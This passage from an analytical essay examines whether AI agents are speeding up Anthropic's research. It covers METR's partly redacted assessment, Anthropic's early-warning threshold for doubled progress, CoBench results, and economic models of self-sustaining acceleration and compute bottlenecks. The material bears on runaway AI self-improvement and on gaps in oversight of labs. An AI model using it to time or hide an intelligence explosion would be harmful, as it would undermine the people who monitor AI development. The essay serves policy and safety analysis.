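Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is a fair reason to keep the details out of a published study of the dangers of faster AI, but it is also a reason to show the evidence to a public body under secrecy rules, not only to an evaluator the company invited. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full version.

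METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access in future. It took no money from Anthropic but used free tokens for the work. One team member had talked to Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

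None of this suggests that METR exaggerated. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and a company about to sell shares has mixed reasons to want such a finding. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to put it together. The doubling is therefore a considered judgement by people who saw far more than anyone else outside Anthropic, and the public can check only the part based on test scores.

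### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of progress.

In August, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".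 Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, and too small for any measurement in METR's assessment to detect. Yet because the threshold was exactly 2, Anthropic could accurately report that it was still below it. A government that used such a threshold would need to specify how much uncertainty it would accept, for example by acting once the central estimate came within 20% of the threshold.

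Anthropic's other route to the threshold, a model that could replace its whole research staff, looked further away. The company tested this with CoBench, a set of real technical problems that its staff had already solved. The model has to find the root cause of each, and Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably handle. The results, as Mowshowitz gives them, were:

| Model | CoBench score |
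|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| "Model 2", for internal use only | 62.8% |
| Level Anthropic associates with replacing its research staff | 85% |

Even a score of 85% would be indirect evidence that an agent can carry out the whole research cycle, because diagnosing a fault that somebody has already noticed is only part of a researcher's job. The test is still closer to a laboratory's real work than most public tests are.

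By early November Anthropic had changed its position, telling investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's reading is reasonable but not certain. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities, while METR's finding covers well-specified tasks. The threshold also requires that further acceleration looks likely if the trend continues. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which gives Cotra's reading some support. Anthropic's policy covers a doubling that the company expects as well as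 one it observes, so saying "may imminently meet" is already close to admitting that the threshold has been met.

Anthropic argues that the threshold is only an early warning. The danger it has in mind is growth in effective compute by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year, far more than a doubled pace would produce. By the time its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to have finished several safeguards, including complete logs of critical AI development and ambitious security projects. Mowshowitz, writing about the August report, judged that the company was not close to having all of them. McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who are responsible for the safeguards, also make the final decision on whether the threshold has been met, and therefore on when the safeguards are due.

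### Why agents fail public tests while Anthropic speeds up

In the shadow evaluations, experts rejected the agents' papers, and on *TASTE* most models chose between research proposals no better than chance. It seems strange that such agents could help a company double its pace.

Anthropic's better models probably explain some of the gap, but not all of it. Its staff had access to models, including Model 2, that were stronger than those in the shadow evaluations. Model 2's CoBench score suggests that the difference is real, but on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. METR had also seen data on internal models when it judged that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. However, researchers described "signs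 of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's agents work with researchers. If an agent's idea is bad, a researcher can notice, stop the run and suggest something else, whereas the agent in a shadow evaluation had to notice the problem itself. The agent still saves the researcher the day or two of implementation. In the invented data-mixture cycle, agents that took over only the eight hours of writing and reviewing code would cut the human labour from 20 hours to 12. Given enough chips, the same researcher could then run about 1.7 times as many trials while still making every important decision. This requires no judgement from the agents, and it fits what the researchers told METR about trying more ideas.

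Help with code alone is unlikely to be enough, though. Cotra argues that because labour is only one input to progress, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. If so, agents at Anthropic must also be taking over a good deal of the debugging, monitoring and analysis, which agents did fairly well even in the shadow evaluations.

The index's tests also have clear answers, which is the kind of work agents do best. Progress on such tasks could double while the ability to choose a research question improved slowly or not at all. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. Davidson (2026) adds in *Updates from METR report* that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and not from more research effort. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported faster growth in time horizons. Their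 evidence supports the acceleration because it comes from outside Anthropic, but their tasks have checkable answers too.

Finally, the speedup may be smaller than the apparent doubling. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. The factor of 1.4 that METR got using all developers' models is consistent with this, and the public scores are not enough to rule it out. But METR's team saw much more than those scores and mostly still settled on about two.

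The second and third of these accounts, human direction and an index of checkable tasks, probably explain most of the puzzle, and both can be true. An inspector could test them by running shadow evaluations on Anthropic's internal models, first with the models working alone and then with a researcher allowed to intervene for an hour a day. If the papers were much better with the researcher's help, human judgement would be what the models lacked. Whatever the result, Anthropic appears to have reached something close to a doubling while people were still choosing the experiments, so a trigger that required agents to complete the research cycle without help would have given no warning of it.

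## From automated experiments to runaway acceleration

Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace while people still chose the experiments, and agents that completed whole cycles would probably speed it up further. The acceleration would run away only if better AI added to research faster than new ideas got harder to find. A group of economists estimated in September 2026 that this feedback was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger. It could become strong enough while people are still part of the research cycle.

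### The labour needed to double the pace

In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, because computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple. At double that pace, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9). If the company can still only triple its computing power, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold (81 ÷ 3). That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

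Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. The simplest assumption is that the two matter equally, which gives the same Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa used for code and other work:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment computing)

Here 1 is the normal level of labour, experiment computing and speed. If experiment computing stays at 1, labour has to rise to 9 for speed to reach 3, because √(9 × 1) = 3. The returns diminish because the extra labour shares the same chips. To go three times as fast, the laboratory must learn three times as much from each hour of chip time, by choosing better experiments or designing ones that need less computing.

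Cotra gets a similar answer. Cotra starts from algorithms that improve two to three times as fast and squares that range to get four to nine times the labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because several months of faster progress have used up easy ideas and keeping up the new pace takes more effort. Ten times the labour means that each researcher would have to do ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times the staff would achieve less, since a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched the increase by hiring any number of people.

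| Estimate | Speed-up of algorithms | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example, with equal weights | 3 times | 9 times |
| Cotra | 2–3 times | 4–9 times at first, about 10 times now |
| Redwood Research | 2.5 times | 5.3 times |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research reads it | Not given | About 8 times |
| Anthropic in April 2026, as Redwood Research reads it | Not given | About 40 times |

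Redwood Research's figure is lower because the organization attributes two-thirds of all progress to algorithms and gives labour slightly more weight than computing (0.55 against 0.45). It also considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress would take 21 times the labour at 0.3, but only 3.7 times at 0.7. Anthropic's figure of 40 times looks too high on any of the central estimates. By Redwood Research's formula, that much labour would make progress more than five times as fast.

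These formulas also offer a rough check on the evidence from Anthropic. In July Kwa estimated that AI multiplied a researcher's output by about 2.5. With equal weights, that would speed up algorithms by √2.5, or 1.6 times, and overall progress by about 1.3 times. This is well short of the 1.9 that METR measured, perhaps because AI helps much more now than it did in July.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that much of the acceleration came from extra computing for experiments. When AI makes researchers faster, chips for experiments become more valuable, so a company has reason to provide more of them. Tripling both labour and experiment computing triples algorithmic progress, which would take nine times the labour if computing stayed the same. Tadepalli calculates that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to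 less than half. But Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw records of the company's computing power, so the argument shows only that 80% could be too high.

### When the acceleration sustains itself

Much of the argument about recursive self-improvement comes from different uses of the term. METR (2026) pointed out in a July note that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for growth that keeps speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the paper that the note accompanied, instead uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that would speed up even if a company stopped adding staff and chips. Anthropic has kept adding both, so its doubled pace does not show that it has reached this point.

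Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration by multiplying three effects:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last, and if it is 0.5, four times as much.

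For the other two effects, the paper measures AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is about 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort to keep progress from slowing, or add about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 50%.

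Dividing 9 by 15 gives a feedback strength of 0.6. Making algorithms 10% more efficient would lead to a further gain of 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, and the total would level off at about 25%. Feedback of this strength speeds up progress considerably but doesn't make it run away. If the strength were above 1, each round would add more than the one before.

METR's note calls the calibration "very loose". It starts from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are unreliable, and the 9% is an average over a period in which AI's help was growing. The paper also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic. Companies could improve the estimate considerably by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

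The research organisation Forethought had reached a more alarming conclusion in 2025, though only about a laboratory that had already automated all its research. It judged that software efficiency had probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, which means a return to research above 1. In a fully automated laboratory, doubling efficiency also lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers. On those assumptions progress keeps accelerating, and Forethought believed the first AI systems able to do all the research might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without extra chips.

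If the return to research is 0.5, full automation would not be enough to cause runaway acceleration. Doubling the number of AI researchers would not make up for ideas that had become four times as hard to find, so progress would slow down after an initial jump. Cunningham and colleagues show that an "intelligence explosion" might not follow once a machine can design better machines, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

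### Whether laboratories would run out of chips

The most common objection to runaway acceleration is that experiments need chips, which more AI labour would not supply. When Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so abundant AI labour would not speed things up enormously. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and, partly to keep the mathematics simple, models algorithmic progress as depending only on computing power for experiments, so that adding any number of researchers would have no effect in the model.

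How strong the brake is depends on how easily labour can stand in for chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. The table shows how much faster algorithms would improve at three values, if labour and chips start with equal weight and the number of chips stays the same:

| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 (poor substitutes) | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 2 (good substitutes) |
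|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double the speed. The columns are fairly close at ten times the labour, so even good measurements of today's laboratories might not be enough to tell which column is right.

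Growth rates give a good reason to doubt the pessimistic column. When labour and chips are poor substitutes, whichever is scarcer limits the pace of research. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the supply of chips has grown about 3.3 times a year and laboratories' staff two to three times. If chips held research back a few years ago, labour should be scarcer by now, and adding AI labour should help a great deal.

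But that reply is based on experiments of a fixed size. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, faster than the supply of chips. If useful experiments have to grow with these models, laboratories can run fewer of them than before. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether small experiments still predict what happens at full scale, as the data-mixture team hoped when it used a model a hundredth of the size. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from laboratories' past spending, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

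Laboratories can also get more out of the chips they have. In *TasteVal*, the best model needed less than half the chip time that experts needed to reach the same result. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a trial of a given quality. And AI companies can spend their growing revenue on more chips, though building data centres takes longer than improving software.

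The most relevant evidence is METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration over the next year. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found that chips were plentiful or that researchers had learned to manage with fewer. The finding is also weak evidence about the effect of a hundredfold increase in labour. Forethought estimated that full automation would initially speed up software progress to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. On that estimate, limits on chips would reduce the acceleration, but it would still be very large.

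### Acceleration that fizzles out

Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down because AI helps with only some kinds of improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, however good the agents are. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, especially in work that is easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run. Once the agents have made those improvements, progress depends on harder work, such as designing new architectures.

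Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a robot that helps pick apples. It can fill many baskets alone, but only from the low branches. An agent like this could complete hundreds of experiment cycles without help and produce one burst of progress, after which people would still have to find the harder improvements. This is a strong reason not to treat a count of completed cycles as a measure of acceleration, though it would be weaker if each new model could find noticeably harder improvements.

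Acceleration could also stay narrow. For the feedback to work, AI has to be good at improving algorithms, but it doesn't have to be good at running a business or judging a philosophical argument. A laboratory's models could therefore get better at AI research at an increasing rate while most of the economy changed little. That would be less disruptive at first, but harder for a government to notice.

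In its July note, METR considers shortages of data and computing power as well as these limits on what AI can improve. It finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them and does not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". That seems right, because most of these limits are plausible but nobody has shown that any would take effect before the acceleration became dangerous.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

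METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) describes a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, how likely a threefold acceleration was. This would mean effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

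| What participants assumed | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

When they imagined such AI, the superforecasters more than doubled their odds, while the experts hardly changed theirs. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many participants already expected that by 2027. The experts did think a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

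The survey had only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so their opinions are a poor guide to the true odds. Participants also had to imagine the ability first and then estimate the acceleration that would follow. At Anthropic, however, the pace roughly doubled before anyone had shown that agents could beat people at month-long, open-ended research. This is less than the survey's threefold acceleration, and METR measured it against a later period. Some close observers had still expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

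The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The superforecasters' median probability estimate was below 0.5% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. Someone can therefore accept everything above about acceleration and still doubt that it would be dangerous.

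### Which comes first

An agent that completes an occasional routine cycle by itself will probably come before dangerous acceleration, and some systems have already done this on a small scale. AI that can replace a research staff will probably come after the acceleration has begun. The invented data-mixture cycle, which took 20 hours of human labour, helps to show why. If AI did most of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, a ninefold speed-up would leave people about 2.2 hours per cycle (20 ÷ 9), enough to choose between ideas the AI has prepared, check the main result and spend an hour deciding whether to scale up.

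The same calculation works for the danger that Anthropic has in mind, growth in effective compute of between a thousand and ten billion times in a year. If computing power still triples, a thousandfold increase requires algorithms to improve about 5.3 times as fast as normal. With equal weights, that takes 28 times the labour, which leaves people 43 minutes per cycle. Ten billion times would take about 400 times the labour and leave them three minutes. The lower end of the range is therefore compatible with people making the main decisions, at least on paper, while the upper end comes very close to full automation. (The calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of ideas, which would reduce people's share further, and any extra chips for experiments, which would increase it.)

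Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a particular level of ability. Burtsev treats the laboratory, including its staff, as one system, and compares the strength of its feedback with how fast research gets harder. Only improvements that survive review, testing and training of the next model count towards the feedback. Suppose AI's potential contribution is twice what is needed to offset the growing difficulty. If 60% of it survives, the feedback strength is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and gains build on each other even though people review everything. If reviewers can't keep up and only 40% survives, the strength falls to 0.8 and the gains die away. An efficient laboratory with many people in the cycle could therefore cross the threshold of 1 before a fully autonomous one whose results are often wrong.

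Laboratories also learn from each other. If two laboratories each have a feedback strength of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances, the combined strength is 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration that neither would sustain alone.

The crossing may be hard to see. At a strength of 1.2, an extra gain grows by at most a fifth with each new generation of models. If generations are three months apart, a 1% advantage would become about 2% after a year, too little to stand out in any of the measurements made so far. Fast progress doesn't prove a crossing either, because a company can also speed up by buying chips and hiring. To tell whether a crossing had caused the speedup, an observer would need to know, over several generations, how much each new model adds to research and how much harder the next improvement has become.
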